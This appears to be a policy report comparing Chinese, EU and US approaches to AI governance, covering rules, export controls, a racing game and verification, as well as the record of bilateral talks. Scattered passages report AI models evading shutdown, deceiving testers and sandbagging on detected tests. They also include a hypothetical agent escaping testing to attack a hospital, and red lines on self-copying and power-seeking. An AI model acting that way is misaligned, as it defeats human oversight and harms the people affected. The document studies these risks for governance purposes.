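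Other evidence suggests that loss of control is not Beijing's main worry. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a report from CAICT, a government research institute, gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it was unlikely in the near term, though it would be very severe. The binding rules fit Thorbecke's reading better than Qing's, since they require tests of how chatbots answer political questions but not of whether models resist being shut down.

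### Chinese and European rules side by side

| | EU | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a duty | selling a general-purpose model, passing 10^25 operations, or using AI in a high-risk field | offering a service to the public, especially one that can influence opinion |
| Whom the rules protect | individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights | the political system and social order, as well as users and consumers |
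| Checks before release | for general-purpose models, the developer's own documents and risk assessment | content tests and a filing that the CAC must accept |
| The state's own uses | some banned or restricted, but military and national security uses exempt | mostly outside the rules on generative AI |
| Frontier models | binding duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect against theft | no separate duties in the Interim Measures; advice in the Framework |

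The two systems differ most in how they treat the state. The AI Act binds public authorities. It bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and uses the rating to treat them badly in unrelated situations. It also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and classes many other uses in policing, migration and the courts as high-risk. These limits have gaps, and the main high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027.

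China's Interim Measures regulate services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a police force builds for its own investigations. The privacy law requires officials to stay within their legal powers when they handle personal information, but it allows cameras that identify people in public places if public security requires them. Jourová's remark at Davos about having no "common language" with China was about the state's use of AI, and these rules support her.

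### Real overlap and shared wording

Jourová also found "a lot of similarities" between the Chinese guidelines and the AI Act. A practical test is how much of a company's compliance work for one regulator would satisfy the other.

Much of the work a company does to meet one side's labelling rules would also help it meet the other's. China and the EU both want machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and both want people to know when they are looking at a deepfake. The Chinese rules are more detailed about what the hidden label must contain, so a company might need two formats, but it could build both into one system. Records of where training data came from would also be useful to both regulators, as would work to reduce discrimination or protect personal information.

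Safety assessments overlap much less. A company could pass all the Chinese content tests without checking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. In a 2024 document, TC260 advised companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make such weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks. A developer could also evaluate its model thoroughly for the AI Office and still fail in China because of the model's answers about the Communist Party. China and the EU both say they regulate according to risk, but the CAC considers a service risky mainly if it can influence many people, while the EU's systemic-risk rules are about what the most capable models can do.

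The EU's and China's approaches to loss of control partly overlap. European regulators share TC260's concerns about behaviour such as models evading shutdown or deceiving the people who test them, and engineers on both sides could probably use many of the same tests for it. But the EU's systemic-risk rules require this work, while China only recommends it, though its promised law could change that.

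## Why is it hard to agree on a common language with China?

China and the EU want AI law to protect partly different things, and they use some of the same words in different senses. China is also racing the United States, and neither can yet reliably check what the other's developers are doing. There is also disagreement over where to negotiate. Jourová's objection at Davos, about the state's power over individuals, describes a real difference, but for frontier AI the race and the lack of reliable checks are probably bigger obstacles.

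### Whom the law protects

Jourová argued that Europe regulates AI to protect individuals, while China also wants to control society. The tests that Chinese chatbots must pass support her argument. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the official standard helped write. In them, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and preserving Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

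The group then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two replied only that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3, named some programmes but also praised the government's efforts. The test was small, but the answers are what you would expect given the rules.

Europe's record is more mixed than Jourová's contrast suggests. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. An intelligence agency could use AI to sort through citizens' messages without breaking the Act, though it would still have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

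The police have exceptions too. If national law allows it, they may scan faces live in public places to find a kidnapping victim, prevent a terrorist attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. The ban on AI that reads people's emotions covers workplaces and schools but not police stations or border posts. Police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

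European law also lets the state use AI in ways that worry people. The clearer difference from China is that someone outside the government can refuse. Live face scanning needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency officials can start scanning and must request approval within 24 hours. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and its privacy law lets officials install cameras for public security without asking a court. Jourová's argument therefore holds as a claim about independent limits on the state, but not as a claim that Europe always puts the individual first.

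Chinese AI rules also have aims other than control. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2023 that controlling information was a central goal of China's main AI rules but not the only one. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, sees a simple principle behind three regulatory measures from July 2026 on ethics, agents and humanlike AI. The principle, which European consumer lawyers would find little to object to, is that AI should assist people and not harm, deceive or exploit them.

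The best reply to Jourová is that a narrow agreement could avoid these disagreements. Two governments can agree to test whether models help amateurs make biological weapons without agreeing on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan. The disagreements would return if the governments agreed to make models "safe" without defining the word.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use it without specifying which one they mean. English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and general harm, and "security" for protection against an attacker or a threat to the state.

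The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators choose between them. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* is a translation, by a research centre at Georgetown University, of the recommended tests for Chinese chatbots. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET's translator chose "safety" in most of the text. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has *anquan* twice in its full title. CSET translates it first as "security" (in "cybersecurity") and then as "safety".

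This affects how far others can rely on a promise. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on what the English version calls "AI safety and security". The Chinese version uses one word for both. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "surprising consensus" in the pledge between Chinese and Western developers about catastrophic risks. The China Media Project noted that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the test standard, in which violations of "core socialist values" come first. Both may be right, because a company can worry about losing control of its models and about offending the censors.

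"Human-centred" is a similar case. The AI Act's first article promotes "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and goes on to mention fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* speaks of "a people-centered approach". Hellström (2025), in *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, explains that Chinese officials understand human security as the security of humankind collectively, with the state as its guarantor rather than a threat to it. Someone in Brussels and someone in Beijing could sign the same sentence and expect different things from it:

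| Official text | A likely reading in Brussels | A likely reading in Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "effectively prevent and defuse AI safety risks" (TC260) | stop models from injuring people, whether through accident or misuse | do that, and stop chatbots from undermining the political system |
| "a people-centered approach" (TC260) | put each person's rights first | put the people as a whole first, with the state acting for them |
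| keep AI "under human control" (China's commerce ministry) | make sure a person can overrule the model or switch it off | do that, and let the state decide who gets the technology |

The reading in the last row comes from context. A commerce ministry spokesperson used the phrase in October 2026 to justify export controls.

Translation problems are easy to exaggerate. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes that English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and the German text of the AI Act, which is as binding as the English one, uses it for people's safety and for national security. European lawyers can tell which meaning is intended from the context. A treaty could also make its meaning clear by naming the behaviour it covers, such as a model copying itself to another computer.

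Governments can also disagree about a name. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The difference is harmless while the two governments are only exchanging views. It would matter more in a treaty, because superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, and a limit on it would not cover most current AI.

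### Controls on chips and models

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. The idea is that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of such chips, and China can't yet make enough good ones itself. The Dutch government also blocks sales to China of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

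People disagree about how well the controls work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. Ynetnews' *China narrows AI gap as Western tech leaders sound alarm at Davos* (2026) says they haven't had the results that many Western analysts expected in 2023. Chinese engineers link large numbers of weaker Huawei chips together, and smugglers bring in American chips through other countries. Both accounts could be true if the controls have slowed China without stopping it. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus in China is that further curbs will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency.

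The United States has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. Decisions like this prompted Amodei's nuclear comparison at Davos the next month.

China is now preparing export controls of its own. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until November 15. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register certain transfers of these technologies in advance. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also ban exports of large models trained on the country's most sensitive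 data and of certain agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure.

According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), other models would need a licence if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. California's SB 53 uses the same compute figure to define a powerful model, but California's regulators want to know how the developer manages the risks, while China's want to know where the model goes.

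The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public, for example through open-source releases, would fall outside the controls, and future open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences. In Rong's examples, exporting Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would require a licence because the model is closed and has more than two trillion parameters. The new rules would hardly affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it ranks in the top ten, because its weights are public.

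The draft makes more sense as an attempt to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. If it aimed only to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, its approach would be backwards, because open models are the hardest to control. Rong links the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion or more before Beijing blocked the sale.

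The ministry says that the list targets no particular country and is meant to keep attack tools away from criminals and other non-state groups. Washington shares that second aim and gave a similar reason for its action against Fable and Mythos in June. But each government acted alone, and each also wants to stay ahead of the other.

### Why both sides may race

Csernatoni (2024) warned in *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* that fear of falling behind may "irreversibly compromise responsible AI practices". A simple game shows how this could happen even if both governments would rather slow down.

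Suppose countries A and B each choose between restraint, meaning a limit on their largest training runs, and racing. Each cell gives invented numbers for what the outcome is worth, first to A and then to B.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 for restraint and 4 for racing, so A does better by racing. If B races, A gets 1 for restraint and 2 for racing, so A again does better by racing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better communication alone doesn't solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise.

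Inspection can change the result. Suppose there is a probability *p* that B catches A cheating early enough to start racing too, so that A ends up with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, to A on average. This is less than the 3 A gets by keeping its word if *p* is above one half. With an 80 percent chance of getting caught, for example, cheating is worth 2.4.

However, if A expects B to race from the start, restraint gives A 1.8 on average and racing gives it 2, even with the same 80 percent chance of noticing in time. Good inspection can keep an agreement going once both sides trust it, but it doesn't get them to start one.

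Danger can change the result even more. Suppose each country that races creates a risk of disaster that lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. If A races alone, it gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets if both show restraint. If both race, each loses 4 points and ends up with −2, while a country that shows restraint while the other races gets −1. Restraint is now better whatever the other side does, so neither country gains by cheating.

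Leaders' beliefs matter most here, and leaders have sent mixed signals. Qing's warning in Qiushi and Trump's "hoax" remark suggest opposite views.

The game doesn't account for China being behind. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China might value mutual restraint at only 1.5 and prefer racing, which would give it 2. The United States could offer something in return, most obviously access to chips, but China could use those chips to catch up if the agreement broke down. Real governments also have to deal with companies with their own plans, and with other countries that might race while the United States and China hold back.

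### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip nearly 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, which would draw around 40 megawatts with their cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A satellite can photograph the building that houses them, along with its power lines and cooling equipment.

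At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the same developer needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts of power, and the building might look like any other data centre.

| What inspectors check | How they could do it | What a rival might learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | sales records, serial numbers, counting them on site | how many chips the country has and where, including smuggled ones |
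| Data centres | satellite images, electricity use, visits | the location and layout of sites that the armed forces may also use |
| Training runs | monitoring devices, limits on links between chips, rerunning samples of the work | training methods and data, perhaps the model's weights |
| Test results | outside experts repeat the developer's tests | what the model can do, and how to make it do dangerous things |

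Ideally an agreement would ban dangerous AI itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* argues that this is impossible for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly to define them. It proposes instead to check that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first rule out computers too weak for such a run, including almost all home computers and small servers, and then monitor the rest.

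*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes continuous checks at declared groups of chips. A data centre could still run existing chatbots. To make secret training difficult, inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data, because training on many chips normally needs faster links than answering users' questions. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

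Neither government seems likely to agree to that today, because it would give an international body control over equipment worth billions of dollars. The technical distinction between training and ordinary use is also getting weaker. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers and getting scores for them, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* is more optimistic about the long run. It describes six largely independent ways to catch cheating. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to get past all of them. But engineers haven't yet built or properly tested much of this technology.

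The secrecy problem may have a partial solution. A developer could record its training run and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each step, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. Inspectors would pick a few steps at random and rerun them on a sealed computer that both governments had examined. The computer would report only whether the results matched, so neither side would have to hand over its weights. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and a government that suspects back doors in the other's chips may not trust it.

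Evidence from 2026 makes some of this look harder. Given Kaplan's figures for Claude, a treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations would already miss some advanced models, and a lower limit would cover many more data centres. Test results have also become less reliable because frontier models show less of their reasoning and some deliberately do worse when they detect a test, so an inspector could repeat a test perfectly and still get a misleading result.

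In the game above, however, verification only has to catch cheating early and often enough that it isn't worth the risk. That seems achievable for runs that need tens of thousands of chips in one place, but nobody has shown that it can be done for smaller or more scattered ones.

### Where to negotiate

Chinese leaders have repeatedly asked for the UN to take the lead on AI. Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and most members are developing countries, many of which share China's interest in getting access to the technology. Western governments have done much of their work on AI in smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies whose AI principles many governments follow. China isn't a member of either group, and it remains outside the international network of AI safety institutes, although it has set up its own counterpart. According to the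 Carnegie Endowment, the counterpart's backers include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

China's commerce ministry has promised to ease technology exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, when the exports support training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. This could give poorer countries a practical reason to join China's organization, whatever they think of China's rules.

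Each side has a fair complaint about the forum the other prefers. When the G7 writes the rules, it asks China to accept a text China had no part in writing. At the UN, 193 governments would have to discuss models that companies in two countries build, and China and the United States can each veto action by the Security Council.

But governments can usually find a forum when they want an agreement. Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit despite some objections, and Trump and Xi didn't need the G7 or the UN to agree on their dialogue. The choice of forum matters most for the EU and smaller countries, because the United States and China could settle things without them.

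### Did arms control need agreement on rights?

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about rights at least as deeply as Europe and China do now. The Soviet government jailed dissidents and stopped many of its citizens from leaving. Both governments still limited their nuclear weapons, because each wanted to survive and neither could win a nuclear war.

The United States and the Soviet Union began with communication and with limits they could check. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline. The same year they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1971 each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A year later they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each counted the other's launchers by satellite,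 and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. On-site inspections began only with the 1987 treaty, under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Human rights stayed on the agenda between the United States and the Soviet Union, but mostly separately from arms control. In 1974 Congress passed a law that tied trade benefits for the Soviet Union to letting people emigrate, and the limits on missile launchers stayed in force. So countries don't have to agree about rights before they can agree on preventing a catastrophe. Western diplomats could in principle criticise Chinese surveillance while negotiating with China about runaway AI.

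The ban on biological weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union also signed in 1972 is a less encouraging case. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biological weapons are harder to check for than missiles because a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, while missile silos are big and easy to count. Giant data centres for frontier AI are also big and easy to count, but a copied model or a better training method is at least as easy to hide as a germ.

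The comparison fails in other ways too. The superpowers had reached rough parity by 1972, so a freeze didn't leave either of them in second place. Governments owned the missiles, whereas frontier AI belongs mostly to companies that earn money by improving it and spreading it widely. Everyone also knew what a nuclear weapon would do, but the effects of frontier AI are less certain. The talks that led to the 1972 freeze took two and a half years. If talks on AI had started in mid-2024 and taken as long, the models the negotiators first had in mind would now be obsolete.

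Verification could also bring rights back into the discussion, because some of the methods depend on people who are willing to report cheating. An engineer in California has legal protection for telling the state about certain dangers, but an engineer in Beijing who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run could face prison for revealing state secrets. China could fix this without adopting European ideas about free speech, but it would need to protect a small group of people from its own security services, and other governments would need to believe that it had.

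### Which obstacles weigh most

The September 2026 understandings are the best recent evidence. The two governments agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for incidents without settling their differences over rights, vocabulary or the UN's role. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit still ended without a formal AI agreement. China's published text contains no limit on training and no inspections, which rivalry and weak verification would be expected to block.

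Rivalry is probably the more basic of the two obstacles. Better monitoring equipment would help governments that already wanted a limit, but it wouldn't persuade a government that expects to win the race. After Trump and Xi's earlier meeting in Beijing in May, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

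Jourová's objection carries more weight against a treaty on police surveillance or political censorship, though the AI Act's own exceptions suggest that European governments might not want a very strict one either. For an agreement to report dangerous accidents or to keep AI from helping terrorists build weapons, her objection is mostly a reason to write the text narrowly and define every term.

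## What have direct talks with China produced?

Direct talks with China have produced a signed EU-China plan on unsafe products and two understandings between the United States and China. One is that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the other is that the two governments will set up a channel for serious AI incidents. None of these limits what a developer may build or lets anyone inspect it. Scientists who meet unofficially have agreed on much more, but they can't commit their governments.

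### The EU and China

On September 18, 2023, Jourová met Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing in Beijing for the second EU-China High-level Digital Dialogue, three years after the first. The European Commission listed AI, online platforms, industrial data, research and product safety among the subjects.

According to the Italian news agency ANSA, Jourová warned of "extreme risks" from AI's exponential growth and said they required effective global governance. She also asked for a clear commitment to universal human rights and brought up a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. Four months later at Davos, she separated the two subjects, treating China as a possible partner on extreme risks and a rival on human rights.

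The EU and China agreed to contribute to the UN's work on AI governance but issued no joint text on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023) lists AI among the topics, but not human rights. IAPP (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said Europe and China had "distinct approaches and systems".

The two sides did sign an action plan on the safety of products sold online. In it, the Commission and China's customs administration promised to tell each other quickly about dangerous goods, hold regular workshops and teach online sellers the EU's safety rules. This was a much easier subject than AI, because neither government wants to defend dangerous products and customs officers can open a parcel to check what is inside.

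Jourová also pressed China on its data laws. European companies had told her that the laws didn't define "important data", so they couldn't tell what they were allowed to send abroad. "Nobody is criticizing the Chinese laws," she told reporters, according to the Taipei Times. She wanted them to be clear. In August 2024 the EU and China set up a separate channel for this complaint.

Three weeks after her visit to Beijing, Jourová told Reuters in Kyoto that she saw "a lot of convergence" with Japan on generative AI, but that China was "a totally different thing". With the Japanese, she said, "we do not have to explain to each other basic, basic things" (South China Morning Post, *EU and Japan see converging thinking on generative AI*). She evidently found talks with China slow, but in Beijing she had said that dialogue was still needed although the two approaches were far apart.

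Direct talks with China have produced little on AI. The EU-China summit in Beijing in July 2025 ended with a joint statement on climate change but none on AI. The EU can bargain with access to its market, but this gives it less leverage over Chinese developers that publish their model weights, because they can reach many European users without selling them anything.

### Biden and Xi

According to an analysis from Fudan University, the official US-China talks go back to a November 2023 meeting near San Francisco, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI.

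American and Chinese officials met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry, the economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration of China. The choice of Yang suggests that China saw the meeting at least partly as a way to manage relations with Washington.

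The meeting produced no joint statement, and each government published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The two governments later discussed a second round, but it never took place under Biden.

The presidents got further in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to both readouts, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear promise, and in May a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

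The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches was a diplomatic gain, since China had been refusing to discuss nuclear arms control with the United States. But it didn't require either government to change its plans, because neither intended to let a machine launch its missiles. It also leaves out most of the ways AI could affect a nuclear crisis. For example, an AI system might read the radar data, report an incoming attack and recommend a response to a president who has six minutes to decide. The president would still control the decision, but might make the wrong one because the system was wrong.

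### Trump and Xi

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China's readout listed it among several promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud and infectious diseases, while the American fact sheet was about trade.

Their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue on AI, a subject the American announcement doesn't mention. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. Two days after its release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same, so the agreement was probably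 real.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI at trade talks in New York on September 20 (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety problems and said the leaders would consider it. According to Caixin, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the AI talks did not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which had been China's main complaint in Geneva.

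Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the fullest text so far. Both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for incidents. They promised the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The two versions otherwise match closely, apart from the dispute over what to call the technology.

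Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

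Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at a Chinese company and breaks into an American hospital's computers. American officials trace the attack to China and have to decide whether it was deliberate. A quick warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation, but Beijing can only send one if the company has told it what happened and officials are willing to admit the failure to a rival. Washington also has to believe the warning, which is difficult because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A channel for such warnings would work better if the two governments had already agreed what evidence to send, such as logs of the agent's actions.

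Bessent described more ambitious plans on November 10. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. That would bring the talks close to what the AI Office and the British institute do. But this was an American official's expectation, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

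### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

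The first promise would apply to a single drone choosing its target, while the second would allow that as long as the strike wasn't "major". Both require less than the Lima statement did for nuclear weapons, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

China's readout doesn't confirm either of them. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account doesn't mention military AI. It also doesn't mention a session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as the November round.

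Xi may well have agreed to something like what Bessent described, since it follows naturally from the Lima statement, but for now the claim rests on one side's account of a conversation. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

A separate dispute over chips was still unresolved when the leaders parted, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

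### Which subjects produced a text

| Subject | Who discussed it | Official text from both sides? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe products sold online | EU and China | yes, a signed action plan (2023) |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | US and China | yes, in both readouts (2024) |
| Warnings about AI incidents | US and China | yes, but without definitions or procedures (2026) |
| Other military uses of AI | US and China | only a general call for prudence (2024) |
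| Testing models before release | US and China | no, only Bessent's stated plans |
| AI and human rights | EU and China | no |
| Export controls on chips | US and China | no |

The talks have produced agreed texts only on subjects where neither side had to stop doing anything it wanted to do. China would have had to change how it polices Xinjiang to satisfy Jourová, and the United States would have had to give up part of its lead to satisfy China on chips. A limit on large training runs would also require a concession of this kind.

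Pre-release testing is the most promising of the unsettled subjects. Officials could compare methods for checking whether a model tries to deceive its testers, and they wouldn't have to hand over the model to do so. Comparing tests of hacking or weapons abilities would be riskier, because the tests could reveal how to use those abilities.

### What the scientists agreed

Scientists have found it much easier to write joint texts. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

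At the first dialogue, in England in October 2023, participants asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of ability. They also wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines that no AI system should cross. A later meeting in Venice focused on emergency plans and verification, and one in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on keeping advanced AI under human control.

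Li Qiang had asked for a red line at Davos two months before the Beijing meeting without saying where it should be. The scientists did say, and all five of their lines have close matches in the EU's Code of Practice and in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework:

| Red line proposed in Beijing | EU Code of Practice | TC260's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| copying or improving itself without human approval | lists both abilities as sources of risk | warns of self-copying and of faster and faster self-improvement |
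| unduly increasing its own power | lists power-seeking as a source of risk | warns that AI might seek power and try to take control |
| greatly helping someone design weapons of mass destruction | a risk every signatory to the safety chapter must assess | lists it as a risk |
| carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself | a risk every signatory to the safety chapter must assess | warns that an agent might start an attack |
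| persistently misleading its designers or regulators about these abilities | lists deception and evading oversight as sources of risk | cites models that hid what they had done |

However, both documents treat the red lines as risks for developers to manage. Under the Code, the developer of a model that can improve itself has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, whereas under the scientists' proposal no such model should exist.

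It is also hard to tell how much the dialogues contributed, because Western companies and governments were already worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks in 2023. The clearest links are through Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety rules, and Xue Lan, who took part in the Beijing dialogue and leads an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. The proposal on research budgets has had no visible effect on law in the EU, the United States or China.

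Other unofficial channels are more discreet. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019, including human control of military systems. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. Such meetings let people try out ideas that officials can't yet discuss. They may have contributed to the Lima statement, but American diplomats were also asking for the same promise through official channels.

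### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a government research institute.

The association is a coalition, unlike the British institute, which is a single government body with its own testers. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2025 that the association's main jobs were to represent China abroad and advise the Chinese government. Some of its members test models, but a foreign institute that wants a joint test has to work out which member could run it and whether that member can speak for the Chinese government. The association has mostly met foreign specialists at conferences, such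 as the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

Foreign institutes can test many Chinese models without permission because the weights are public. CAISI, the American testing centre, tested several DeepSeek models in this way in September 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives, so this American evaluation had a political element too.

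Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude or GPT, whose weights are secret. A joint programme that treated both countries' models alike would therefore need help from the American companies and, after the events of June 2026, probably permission from the US government.

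## What do the AI summits and the networks of safety institutes do?

The AI summits produce non-binding declarations and the safety institutes work out how to test advanced models, but neither makes rules. The EU, the United States and China have all signed two of the summit declarations. In the first, in 2023, they warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. The second, in 2026, contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Governments have also created a regular scientific report, a code of conduct for developers and a human rights treaty, but China takes part only in the report.

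### From Bletchley to New Delhi
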